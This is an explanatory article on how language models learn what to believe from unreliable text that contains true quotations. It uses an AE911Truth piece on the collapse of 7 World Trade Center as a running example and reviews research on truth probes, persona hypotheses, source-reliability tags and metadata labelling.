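# How language models learn what to believe from unreliable text that contains true claims

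## Why a true quotation in a false article is hard to learn from

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the text of an enormous collection of documents. Much of that text comes from the web, which contains hoaxes, propaganda and honest mistakes as well as reference works and court records. Unreliable documents are rarely entirely false. A hoax may give the right date, cite a real law, or quote a real expert word for word. Researchers would like a model to learn the true parts without the rest, but they disagree about how to do this.

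The article *free fall acceleration* shows the difficulty. It comes from AE911Truth, a campaign group that attributes the collapse of 7 World Trade Center, a 47-storey office building in New York, to controlled demolition. The building fell on 11 September 2001 after burning for almost seven hours. The campaigners first report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that investigated the collapse, acknowledges about 2.25 seconds of free fall. They then quote David Chandler, a physics teacher who thinks no natural collapse could produce free fall, and end with the hypothesis that someone demolished the building.

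The campaigners have NIST's measurement right. NIST's *FAQs* (2011) divide the 5.4 seconds of visible descent into three stages, and in the middle one, from 1.75 to 4.0 seconds, the north face fell at the acceleration of gravity. NIST attributes this to the exterior columns of the lower storeys, which had buckled in the first stage and no longer held anything up. The campaigners mention the buckling in passing, dispute it, and then tell their readers that NIST's final report gave no explanation for the free fall. They also leave out NIST's finding on explosives. NIST calculated that the smallest blast able to break the critical column would have been 130 to 140 decibels loud half a mile away, and found that no witness reported such a noise and no recording captured one.

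A careful reader with NIST's account to hand could still take a fair amount from the article:

- NIST measured a spell of free fall.
- Its draft report of August 2008 had denied one, and the final report reversed this.
- Chandler believes the measurement points to demolition.

The same reader would reject Chandler's inference, the charge that NIST explained nothing, and the conclusion about demolition. In *engineers assess the truth in ae911truth* (2021), structural engineers explain why most of their colleagues also reject that conclusion.

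The *wrapper* is the article, story or post, including whatever its writers say in their own voice. An *embedded claim* is a claim that the wrapper attributes to someone else, by quotation or paraphrase. This wrapper contains at least two embedded claims from different speakers. Both quotations may be accurate, but only one is a good guide to what happened to the building.

### What the training loss counts

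Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A training program then looks up the token that did come next and nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that this token would get a higher probability another time. The quantity that goes down in the process is the cross-entropy loss, which *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives in its standard form:

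$$L = -\sum_k \log p(x_k \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})$$

The training loss is a sum over every token of every document. Suppose a text reads "the building came down in free" and the next token is "fall". That token adds 2.30 to the loss (using natural logarithms) if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9.

The training objective has no term for truth; *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) says it "carries no prior toward truth". It scores all text the same way, whether the text is a NIST engineer's sentence, a campaigner's quotation of it, a denial of it or a line of dialogue in a thriller.

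The model need not learn to accept every claim, because each probability is conditional on all the earlier tokens, including phrases such as "NIST acknowledges that" or "it is a myth that". If different words tend to follow different speakers, keeping track of the speaker will improve the model's predictions and lower its loss, though this doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so.

There is even some incentive to track truth, though at a level that suits quotations badly. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked at a corpus of news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If those were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases, and the researchers found 0.09%. Put another way, one false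 mention raises the chance that another from the same article is false from about 2% to about 4%. (Labels of this kind grade whether the event happened as the text presents it, so they are a stand-in for false statements, and the effect is modest.)

They then built an artificial language to see what such clustering would do. Each document has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that infers from the first pair whether the attributes are correct or random can predict the last token better. When there are very many possible attributes, this reduces its loss on that token by the binary entropy of $\rho$, which is one bit when half the documents are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small networks trained on this language learned an internal signal that separates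 true documents from false ones. The team also found that false statements early in a text bias the later predictions of ordinary pretrained models.

A model that has learned one truth signal per document will give less credence to NIST's measurement when it appears in the AE911Truth article, as it will to everything else there. If the article reads like a sober engineering report, the same signal may instead lead the model to give more credence to Chandler's inference. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn a finer signal, because the artificial documents contain no quotations. But a single signal per document is easy to learn and lowers the loss.

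### Three occasions for reading the same article

A model can meet the AE911Truth article at different points in its life, and the effects differ.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a vast body of text. The article is one of a great many documents, so it changes the weights only very slightly, and its effect competes with that of everything else written about the building. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that any such body of text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". It also proves that a model would make errors even if its training text were error-free, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. This is a different problem from believing a false article, though the two can look alike in the model's output.

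*Finetuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of text. Developers use it in post-training, the stage that turns a "base" model into a usable assistant. Experimenters use it because they can choose which documents to add and because pretraining a large model from scratch is very expensive.

A model can also read the article *in context*, when a user pastes it into the prompt or a search tool fetches it. This doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the model has a separate store of notes. The model can also use all its prior training to judge the article. A finding about pasted articles is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of what the same articles would do in pretraining.

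### How researchers find out what a model believes

*Belief* here means a claim that a model asserts and also uses in related tasks and when challenged. It implies nothing about inner experience. There is decent evidence that this definition is useful, at least for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used some of a model's answers on a case to infer its degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

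Asking a direct question is the most obvious test of whether a model believes a claim, but also the weakest, because a model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that one model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as a group of other speakers who agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. They also tested the model on around eight related facts for each question. Under one form of this pressure, the model lost 17.6% of its accuracy where it had the related facts right, and 28.8% where it did not. A model seems to hold an answer more firmly when the answer fits with its other knowledge.

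Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller set of tests in *Believe It or Not*. One of their planted falsehoods was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They trained a model on documents that took this for granted, then asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe a commercial bakery's safety rules, and roughly estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. None of these tasks mentioned the claim. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one.

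The researchers then challenged the claims they had planted by telling the model that somebody had finetuned it on something false and asking it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The model tended to give up claims planted by prompt but kept many of those planted by finetuning.

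However, challenging a model's answer is an imperfect test of whether it believes a claim. According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user merely asks "Are you sure?", probably because they learned to defer to users in post-training. A model that changes its answer may be agreeing with the user without doubting the claim.

The remaining method uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They fit the probe on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to the claim in question. This avoids relying on the model's answers, which may reflect politeness or play-acting, but the result is hard to interpret. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, concede that a probe may respond to how coherent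 or how likely a statement is. Slocum and colleagues warn that even when a probe separates planted facts from genuine ones, it may be detecting some quirk of the training documents, so the separation need not mean that the model disbelieves the planted facts.

The measures can give different results in practice. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned a model to play historical figures such as Darwin, and it took on the identity 98% of the time. But it defended the period's false beliefs in only 14% of cases when challenged, and reasoned from them in 35%. The probe reading moved by 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. With a deeper form of character training, the model defended such beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time, but the probe reading still moved by only 0.12. A model that recites the demolition theory in a campaigner's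 voice may not believe it, and a single test will seldom show whether it does.

Belief also comes in degrees. A model is *calibrated* if about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels. Suppose it answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and another 100 with 60%. If it gets 80 of the first group and 60 of the second right, it is calibrated. If it gets 60 right in both groups, it is overconfident in the first. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that answers "50%" to every question on a true-or-false quiz with equal numbers of each is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true.

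Kalai and colleagues argue that base models come out of pretraining roughly calibrated to their training text, and that post-training can disrupt this calibration. If 40% of the documents that answer a question repeat a myth, a model that matches the text will give the myth a probability of 0.4, even though it is false.

### One claim, two reliabilities

A small calculation shows what a model would have to keep track of. The numbers are illustrative and come from no measurement.

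Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.5 of being true. A well-informed speaker asserts it with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. The reader sees only an article that quotes the speaker. The article's writer quotes faithfully with probability 0.9, and otherwise makes up a quotation, which asserts the claim with probability 0.5. If the article contains a quotation that asserts the claim, how likely is the claim to be true?

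If it is true, such a quotation appears with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.905$$

and if it is false, with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.095.$$

By Bayes' rule the new probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.905}{0.5 \times 0.905 + 0.5 \times 0.095} = 0.905.$$

Getting the quotation second-hand lowers the reader's confidence very little, since hearing the speaker directly would put it at 0.95. The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions.

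| Situation | Chance of seeing the assertion if the claim is true | If it is false | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good speaker, heard directly | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Good speaker, writer faithful 90% of the time | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| Good speaker, writer faithful 20% of the time | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Claim scored as the article's own | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Poor speaker (0.6 if true, 0.4 if false), writer faithful 99% of the time | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.60 |

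The fourth row shows the mistake to worry about. The article's writer is unreliable, and asserts the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. A reader who treats the quotation as the writer's own opinion gives the claim a probability of only 0.60, and so loses most of the evidence from the speaker. In the last row, a careful newspaper quotes a crank. The newspaper's care establishes that the crank made the claim, but it is little evidence that the claim is true.

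A model needs to judge the reliability of the quoted speaker separately from that of the article. It also needs to judge the article's quotations separately from its other claims, because an article can quote accurately while making false claims of its own. AE911Truth has good reason to quote NIST exactly, since anyone can look the passage up and a real admission from an official opponent helps its campaign far more than an invented one. Other writers do invent quotations, and a model could only distinguish their quotations from real ones with some evidence of *provenance*, or where the words came from. The best evidence would be the same measurement on NIST's own site.

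### True quotations that mislead

The calculation holds only if the writer passes on whatever the speaker said, but real writers choose what to quote. NIST published long technical reports on the building, and a determined campaigner could probably have found an awkward-sounding passage in them whether or not there had been a demolition. Suppose the chance of finding one is 0.95 if the demolition story is true and 0.90 if it is false (illustrative figures again). A reader who began at even odds should then raise the probability of demolition only to 0.95/1.85, or about 0.51. So the same quotation can give a reader strong reason to believe in the free fall but almost no reason to believe in the explosives.

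True statements are often used to mislead people. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, sorted 2,052 misleading public messages by their main mechanism, which was unsupported inference in 24.8%, omission or selective presentation in 17.6%, and outright fabrication or alteration in about 16%. One of Yi's examples is a post with accurate figures on poverty under two US presidents, which invites readers to credit or blame the presidents and gives little attention to the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports cherry-picking in 20.4% of 214,646 fact-checked claims and missing context in 11.4%. False attribution is also among the five most common strategies there, so it isn't safe to assume that a quotation is faithful. Both collections consist of messages that fact-checkers chose to examine, so the shares may not hold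 for unreliable text in general.

Facts reported selectively can do more damage than false claims. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes a study of Covid-19 vaccine content on Facebook by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They estimated that factual stories with a vaccine-sceptical slant, such as one about a healthy young person who died after being vaccinated, had 46 times the effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false. This figure compares total effects, so it reflects how many people saw the stories as well as how persuasive they were.

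Language models can be misled in the same way. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models sets of true fragments, selected and arranged to suggest a rumour that no single fragment established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the fragments placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and the model concluded that he had been the first victim. The models read the fragments in context, so the result shows how they judge evidence when answering, but not what they would learn from it in training.

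Checking quotations against their source does not solve this problem. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that backed its answers with verified quotations from web pages, and acknowledges that the evidence could still be cherry-picked. To handle the AE911Truth article well, a model has to attribute the measurement to NIST and the opinion to Chandler, and recognize how little either supports the article's story.

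### Four views

Researchers disagree about how to handle true quotations in unreliable documents. One view is that training on enough varied text teaches a model which sources and speakers to trust. Another is that developers should label documents with their source, quality or truth, so that the model learns each text along with a sign of how far to believe it. A third approach is to remove unreliable documents before training and accept losing any true quotations in them. A fourth is to have the model retrieve several sources when it answers, compare them and check who said what.

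## The view that models can work out reliability for themselves

The case for leaving reliability to the model starts from the point that keeping track of the speaker lowers a model's loss. Physicists, cranks, press officers and novelists would finish the same sentence in different ways, so the best prediction is a mixture over the possible authors $a$:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_a p(a \mid \text{text so far})\, p(\text{next} \mid a, \text{text so far})$$

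Suppose half the authors writing about a question are reliable and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the others give it 20% of the time. Without evidence about which kind of author is writing, a model should give the right answer a probability of 0.55. If the style of the opening makes it 80% likely that the author is reliable, that probability should rise to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

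If models can work out reliability for themselves, nobody has to decide in advance which sites to trust. The model can use far more clues than would fit in a label, and its estimate of reliability can vary with the subject and the kind of sentence. A good enough predictor could in principle learn that campaigners like AE911Truth copy official measurements accurately but draw bad conclusions from them, because that pattern helps to predict both their articles and everyone else's. Developers could then keep all the text, including the true quotations, and use post-training to make the model answer as a reliable author would. Whether models learn patterns this specific has to be tested, and most of the evidence concerns much coarser ones.

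### Truthful authors as a group

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a testable hypothesis. They call each source of text an agent. No agent is right about everything, so a model that learned about agents one at a time would have no general notion of truth. But truthful agents may have things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model could use these to group them. The researchers call each group's shared profile a *persona*. On their account, a model infers from the start of a text whether it comes from a truthful persona and continues accordingly, which can work only if truthful agents do resemble one another.

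Their first test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, and Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They recorded Alpaca's activations while it read each question, let it answer, and had another model judge whether the answer was truthful. They then used a linear probe to predict that verdict from the activations for the question alone. The probe reached about 65% on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, and beat chance in five of the six largest topic categories. The researchers suggest that the style of the question, or a false assumption in it, predicted whether the answer would be truthful. The result is compatible with personas, but a probe that only detected which questions were tricky might score as well.

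They also finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while finetuning on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Human judges were stricter but saw the same pattern. A model can't work out whether one day's weather reflects the climate from learning that blood type has no influence on personality, so the researchers conclude that the training changed which persona the model adopted. A quarter of this training data worked as well as all of it, and finetuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't produce a similar gain.

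The researchers acknowledge that a model could improve on TruthfulQA just by becoming contrarian, because many of the questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from another test, truthful finetuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though untruthful finetuning lowered it to 31%.

The arithmetic experiment is the most informative of the three, because the researchers controlled the training text. They trained a small network from scratch on equations written by artificial agents, and each equation started with a token that named its agent. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, if a symbol's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful agent given 3 and 2 would usually write 5, and an untruthful one would usually write 1.

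In one version of the data, truthful agents used the true meaning of every operator 80 to 100% of the time, and untruthful agents did so 0 to 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. Some agents still used the true meaning of each operator, but no group of agents was truthful about all of them. A probe for truthfulness scored higher on networks trained on the first version, and its scores varied widely on networks trained on the second.

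The researchers then showed the network new agents' work on three operators and tested it on a fourth. When the data included a truthful group, the network gave true answers on behalf of a new agent with a truthful record. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the most truthful newcomer, because the agent most similar to that newcomer was wrong about the fourth operator. Apparently, a network can extend trust from one subject to another only if honest sources resemble each other.

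The network also encoded both answers. Whichever agent it was imitating, probes could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79%, compared with less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues think the network computes both answers and then selects one, which would explain why so little finetuning has such a large effect.

Real text is harder because it seldom names its author in the first token and because truthful people disagree with each other. Each equation also has only one author, so the experiment can't show what a network does when an untruthful agent accurately repeats a truthful one.

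### What became of the persona idea

A model can learn to tell true documents from false ones without clues of style. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks on an artificial language that contained no such clues, and the networks still learned the distinction. They memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training, and the signal for truth appeared abruptly at around batch 7,500, after about a million examples. Small networks trained on simple English statements followed the same course. In Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, the correct completion of the next sentence was 4.55 times less likely when a prompt began with two false sentences than when it began with two true ones. Pushing the model's activations in the "true" direction tended to make the correct completion more likely again.

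However, this work defines "truth" as the most frequent answer in training for a given subject. That definition works for capital cities, but where most documents repeat a myth, a model using this signal would treat the correction as false. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* makes the related point that false claims could go unfiltered if they form a coherent system.

Other work supports the claim that models represent kinds of speaker from early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to four character traits. These directions were present within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, a model with public checkpoints, and could still steer the finished assistant's behaviour. Reliability is different from character, and the way models represent it is more complicated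 than a single truthful persona. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have a general direction for truth as well as narrower ones for particular domains, and that post-training rearranges them, moving sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) further from other kinds of untruth.

The persona idea has also become a theory of how assistants form. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate the speakers in its training text, because their consistent traits, values and style make their writing easier to predict. Post-training then builds an assistant from fragments of many of these speakers. On this theory, the assistant inherits its values, and presumably its standards of evidence, from those fragments, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to train on everything and deal with unreliable text afterwards.

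### Learning more from a reliable source

The discussion so far is mostly about how a model continues a text, given clues about who wrote it. Training can rely on this view only if the model also *learns* more from reliable documents than from unreliable ones.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Taken out of context*. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots, attributed to two made-up news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that contradicted each other. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included a description with no source, which matched TechNews in a share of cases set between 50% and 100%. When asked about the other 20 chatbots, the model tended to recall what the more reliable source had written. Early results were inconclusive when the model had to behave like the chatbot instead of recalling its description.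 Under the definition of belief used here, the recall result alone doesn't establish much about what the model believed.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) designed a cleaner experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. *Meta-learning* usually refers to special algorithms that train a model to learn better. The researchers claim that ordinary training can have a similar effect, changing how strongly a model learns from later text according to signs that the text is useful. They call this *implicit meta-learning*.

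They took 4,000 famous people from a database and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They rounded most dates to the decade or century so that a birthday wouldn't identify anyone. Then they replaced every name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz". A separate line, which they call a *definition*, links an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first string is a *tag*, six random characters that represent a source. Definitions and questions are separate training documents, so a definition only helps with a question if the model remembers it.

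In Stage 1 the model learns from tagged definitions of aliases and from questions and answers about the people those aliases stand for. One tag appears only on correct definitions, so if the definition links "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" is "Queen". The other appears only on wrong ones. For example, a definition may link "abc" to Socrates while the answers about "abc" describe someone who lived in the United Kingdom. In Stage 2 the model sees definitions of new aliases for new people but no questions, so the tags are its only clue to which definitions are reliable.

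| Stage | Tag on the definition | Do the training answers agree with it? | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | Always | 1,000 |
| 1 | Unreliable | Never | 1,000 |
| 1 | No definition, alias only | – | 400 |
| 1 | No definition, real name | – | 400 |
| 2 | Reliable | No questions in training | 320 |
| 2 | Unreliable | No questions in training | 320 |
| 2 | Never seen before | No questions in training | 320 |
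| Test only | No definition | – | 240 |

After Stage 2, the researchers asked Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, about the new aliases and counted how often its answers fitted the definitions. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds, each with fresh tags, aliases and groupings. The model's answers fitted the definitions with the reliable tag more often than those with the unreliable tag, although nothing in Stage 2 rewarded this. The model learned to predict both sorts of definition about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

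The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant". The gap was wider when they simply asked for the name behind an alias, though the model got fewer of these questions right overall.

Two further results are reasons to be cautious about saying that the model learns which sources to trust. First, it partly learned the wrong definitions even in Stage 1, where they could only hurt its performance, because it did slightly worse on people with a wrong definition than on people with none. Second, when the researchers asked for names after Stage 2, the model did better on definitions with the never-seen tag than on those with the reliable one. They have no explanation for this, and the order reversed when they merged the two stages into a single training run. The model seems to learn to favour one familiar source over another, but it's much less clear that it favours a source with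 a good record over one it has never seen.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect is stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at a billion parameters, perhaps because smaller models have learned too little about Socrates to detect that the answers contradict the definition. This mildly supports the view, since today's models are far larger.

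Larger batches weaken the effect. A batch is the set of documents that the training program averages over before each change to the weights. When the batch contained nearly the whole dataset, the effect almost disappeared, but the model also did worse at everything.

The effect depended on the name coming last, as in the standard order of tag, alias, name. It disappeared in most other orders, whereas a human reader who trusted a source would do so regardless of word order. This sensitivity to order fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

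In the most telling variation, the researchers made the good tag wrong some of the time and the bad tag right equally often. When both were right half the time, the tag made no difference, and the model absorbed the definitions that agreed with the answers. The more informative the tags were, the more the model favored definitions with the good tag. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the good tag more than right definitions with the bad one, even though it had seen answers about the same people that showed which definitions were right.

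The model learned about reliability, but it gave the source's record more weight than direct evidence on the claim, which could lead it to reject a true claim in an unreliable article. NIST's free-fall measurement in an AE911Truth article is like a correct definition from the experiment's unreliable source. However, the measurement also appears on NIST's own site, while no definition in the experiment had a second, more reliable source.

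Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect again in Llama 2 7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models, and with questions about films and books, though it appears to be smaller there. They also report it in T5-3B, which has a different architecture, but those results are unclear. The difference was barely visible in Stage 1 with the questions about people, and there was no effect in the two-stage version with films and books. A small network trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak but statistically clear effect, so pretraining on ordinary language isn't necessary. An image classifier also learned to favour definitions with one pattern of pixels at the top over those with another, so the effect doesn't require language. This breadth suggests a general property of how neural networks learn. But every dataset was a toy one, and the researchers leave testing on the text that real models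 train on to future work.

### Two possible mechanisms

For any document, the training program computes a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the weights to predict that document better. If the gradients of two documents point the same way, learning one improves predictions on the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that Stage 1 aligns the gradients of reliably tagged definitions with those of the matching questions, so learning a new definition with that tag also improves the answers. With the other tag, the gradients are less aligned, so the model can memorize the definition without changing its answers as much.

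They tested this by measuring

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(g(D_i),\, g(Q_{ij})\big),$$

where $D_i$ is one of $n$ definitions, $Q_{ij}$ is one of the $k$ questions about the same person, and $g$ is the gradient. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Even before the model had trained on any Stage 2 definitions, the average was higher for those with the reliable tag. A different measure, the squared distance between gradients, showed no difference or the opposite one, probably because the reliable tag also produced longer gradients.

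Training may align the gradients because small batches favour weights at which the gradients of different batches agree. Earlier theoretical work found this effect, and found that it weakens as batches grow. The batch-size result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because large batches hurt performance generally.

The other proposed mechanism is *selective retrieval*, in which the model stores definitions in slightly different places in its weights depending on their tag. During Stage 1 it learns that retrieving from only one of these places helps it answer questions. It stores new definitions in the same place as old ones with the same tag, and so treats them the same way.

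To look for this, the researchers trained a probe to identify which tag had introduced an alias, using the model's activations as it answered a question about that alias. The probe failed with the standard word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The failure is only some evidence that the information is absent, but it suggests that the model doesn't retrieve the source and then use it to assess the claim. The model seems to discount the claim either when it learns it or through a learned way of retrieving it that leaves no readable record of the source. If so, a model that had wrongly discounted a source would have no simple way to revise what it had learned from it.

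The model may also learn what the tags mean, roughly "is" and "is not". The researchers like this reading but say it wouldn't have predicted the result, since nothing in the training rewards applying the meaning to new people. They also trained the model on definitions with the words "is" or "is not" in place of the tags. It absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when they asked for names, but not when they asked about attributes such as where a person had lived.

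### Follow-ups

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reinterprets both teams' findings as a kind of inference to the best explanation. In effect, the model considers the hypothesis that a source is reliable, and its evidence is that other training documents support what the source's statements imply. This description is attractive because it treats the effect as an example of something models do elsewhere, such as inferring a hidden quantity from hints scattered across their training data, but it doesn't make the effect any larger.

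In *Fresh in memory*, a follow-up by some of the original team, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) examined whether models keep any record of how they learned something. They finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of aliases, one after another. A probe could then tell the aliases of the first set from those of the last with about 90% accuracy, including aliases the probe had not seen before. After some extra finetuning, the model itself could correctly name an alias's training stage about 80% of the time. Thirty more passes through all the data in mixed order reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

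So a model can retain something about the circumstances in which it learned a fact. But knowing when it learned a fact doesn't identify the source, and the result depended on training on the sets one at a time. When the researchers mixed all six from the start, the probe did no better than chance. Pretraining mixes documents from good and bad sources, so a record of timing would seldom help to tell them apart.

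Models also seem to make little use of reliability when they read sources in context. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models in 670,000 trials. The models changed their answers more in response to a source's popularity than to its reliability, and neither had much effect. Outside evidence helped most when a model was already inclined towards the right answer. Simple changes to the prompt fixed part of the problem, so the models may know more about sources than they use by default. In synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim, how credible the documents look also makes little difference to whether the model comes to believe the claim.

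### How models represent fiction

An author can write untrue sentences without being unreliable. A novelist who invents a city is neither mistaken nor lying, so a model would be wrong to treat novels as bad reference works. Do models represent fictional statements differently from both truths and falsehoods?

There is evidence that models also represent a third category, statements that are neither true nor false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) studied 16 models using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Some were true, some were false, and some concerned things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Most earlier probes assume that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, so they have to class a sentence like this as one or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad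 trained separate detectors for true, false and neither, then combined them. They found a distinct signal for "neither", and the signals for true and false were not exact opposites. Some common probes did worse than asking the model directly. However, the "neither" statements used made-up names, so the signal may mark unfamiliarity and have little to do with fiction.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, separated the two. In 21 models, they compared statements from existing fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" (the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob), with statements using invented names. They put 100 statements of one kind in the prompt and asked the model whether an unrelated true statement was true, false or neither. They measured the retraction rate, which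 is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the 100 statements but no longer accepted with them.

For city locations, the median retraction rate was 51 to 53% after invented names and 27% after fiction. It fell to 17% when the prompt contained only statements that were correct within their stories. For word definitions, the rate was 49 to 67% after invented words, and 34% and 29% after the two fiction prompts. Models apparently handle fiction they recognize better than claims they don't recognize, but a page of familiar fiction still made a typical model retract a sizeable share of the real-world claims it had accepted.

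The models' internal representations were much more stable than their answers. Dies and colleagues relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true, retrained a probe, and measured the share of factually true statements it stopped recognizing. That share stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicine and 8% for definitions. A model may therefore represent fact and fiction fairly distinctly even when its answers confuse them. The models' weights were fixed throughout, so this doesn't show what the models would have learned from the fiction in training.

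A category for fiction is also of limited use against hoaxes. The AE911Truth article discusses a real building, a real agency and a real measurement, and presents all of it as fact, so nothing in the article would lead a model to classify it as fiction.

Models can also carry what they learn from fiction into their own behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were finetuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits and behaviours could transfer to the assistant, even though such stories give no direct evidence about what an AI assistant is like. However, the paper studied habits and dispositions rather than factual beliefs, and it used the stories in finetuning, so it doesn't test what happens when models see fiction in pretraining.

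## The view that text should be labelled with its source or quality

A model that has to infer who wrote a text will sometimes guess wrong, and developers often know things about a document that the text doesn't reveal. They usually know which website it came from, and they can use a classifier, a program that sorts or scores text, to rate its quality or identify its topic. On the second view, developers should put this information in front of each document during training, which is called *metadata conditioning*.

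Labelling discards no text. The model can still learn NIST's free-fall measurement from the AE911Truth article, and the label shows where the article came from, so the model doesn't have to guess what kind of text it is reading. After training, a user can ask for reliable text by putting a reliable site's label before a question. If the labels are web addresses, adding them takes almost no work. Nobody has to decide which sites to trust either, because the model can learn what each site is like from its documents.

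### How training with labels works

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the probability of a text. Training with labels teaches it the probability of a text given its label. If $c$ is the label, the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_k \log p(x_k \mid c, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1}).$$

Training usually excludes the label's tokens from the loss, so the model learns to use web addresses without having to predict them.

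*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue as a Reddit user would, unless a label gives the source.

Suppose 60% of the documents that answer a question come from reliable sites and 40% come from unreliable sites. A myth is repeated in 10% of the documents from reliable sites and 85% of those from unreliable sites. A model that matched its training text exactly would give the myth a probability of 0.10 after a reliable site's address, 0.85 after an unreliable site's address, and 0.40 with no address. To do this, the model must learn which sites repeat the myth, but it doesn't have to learn that the myth is false.

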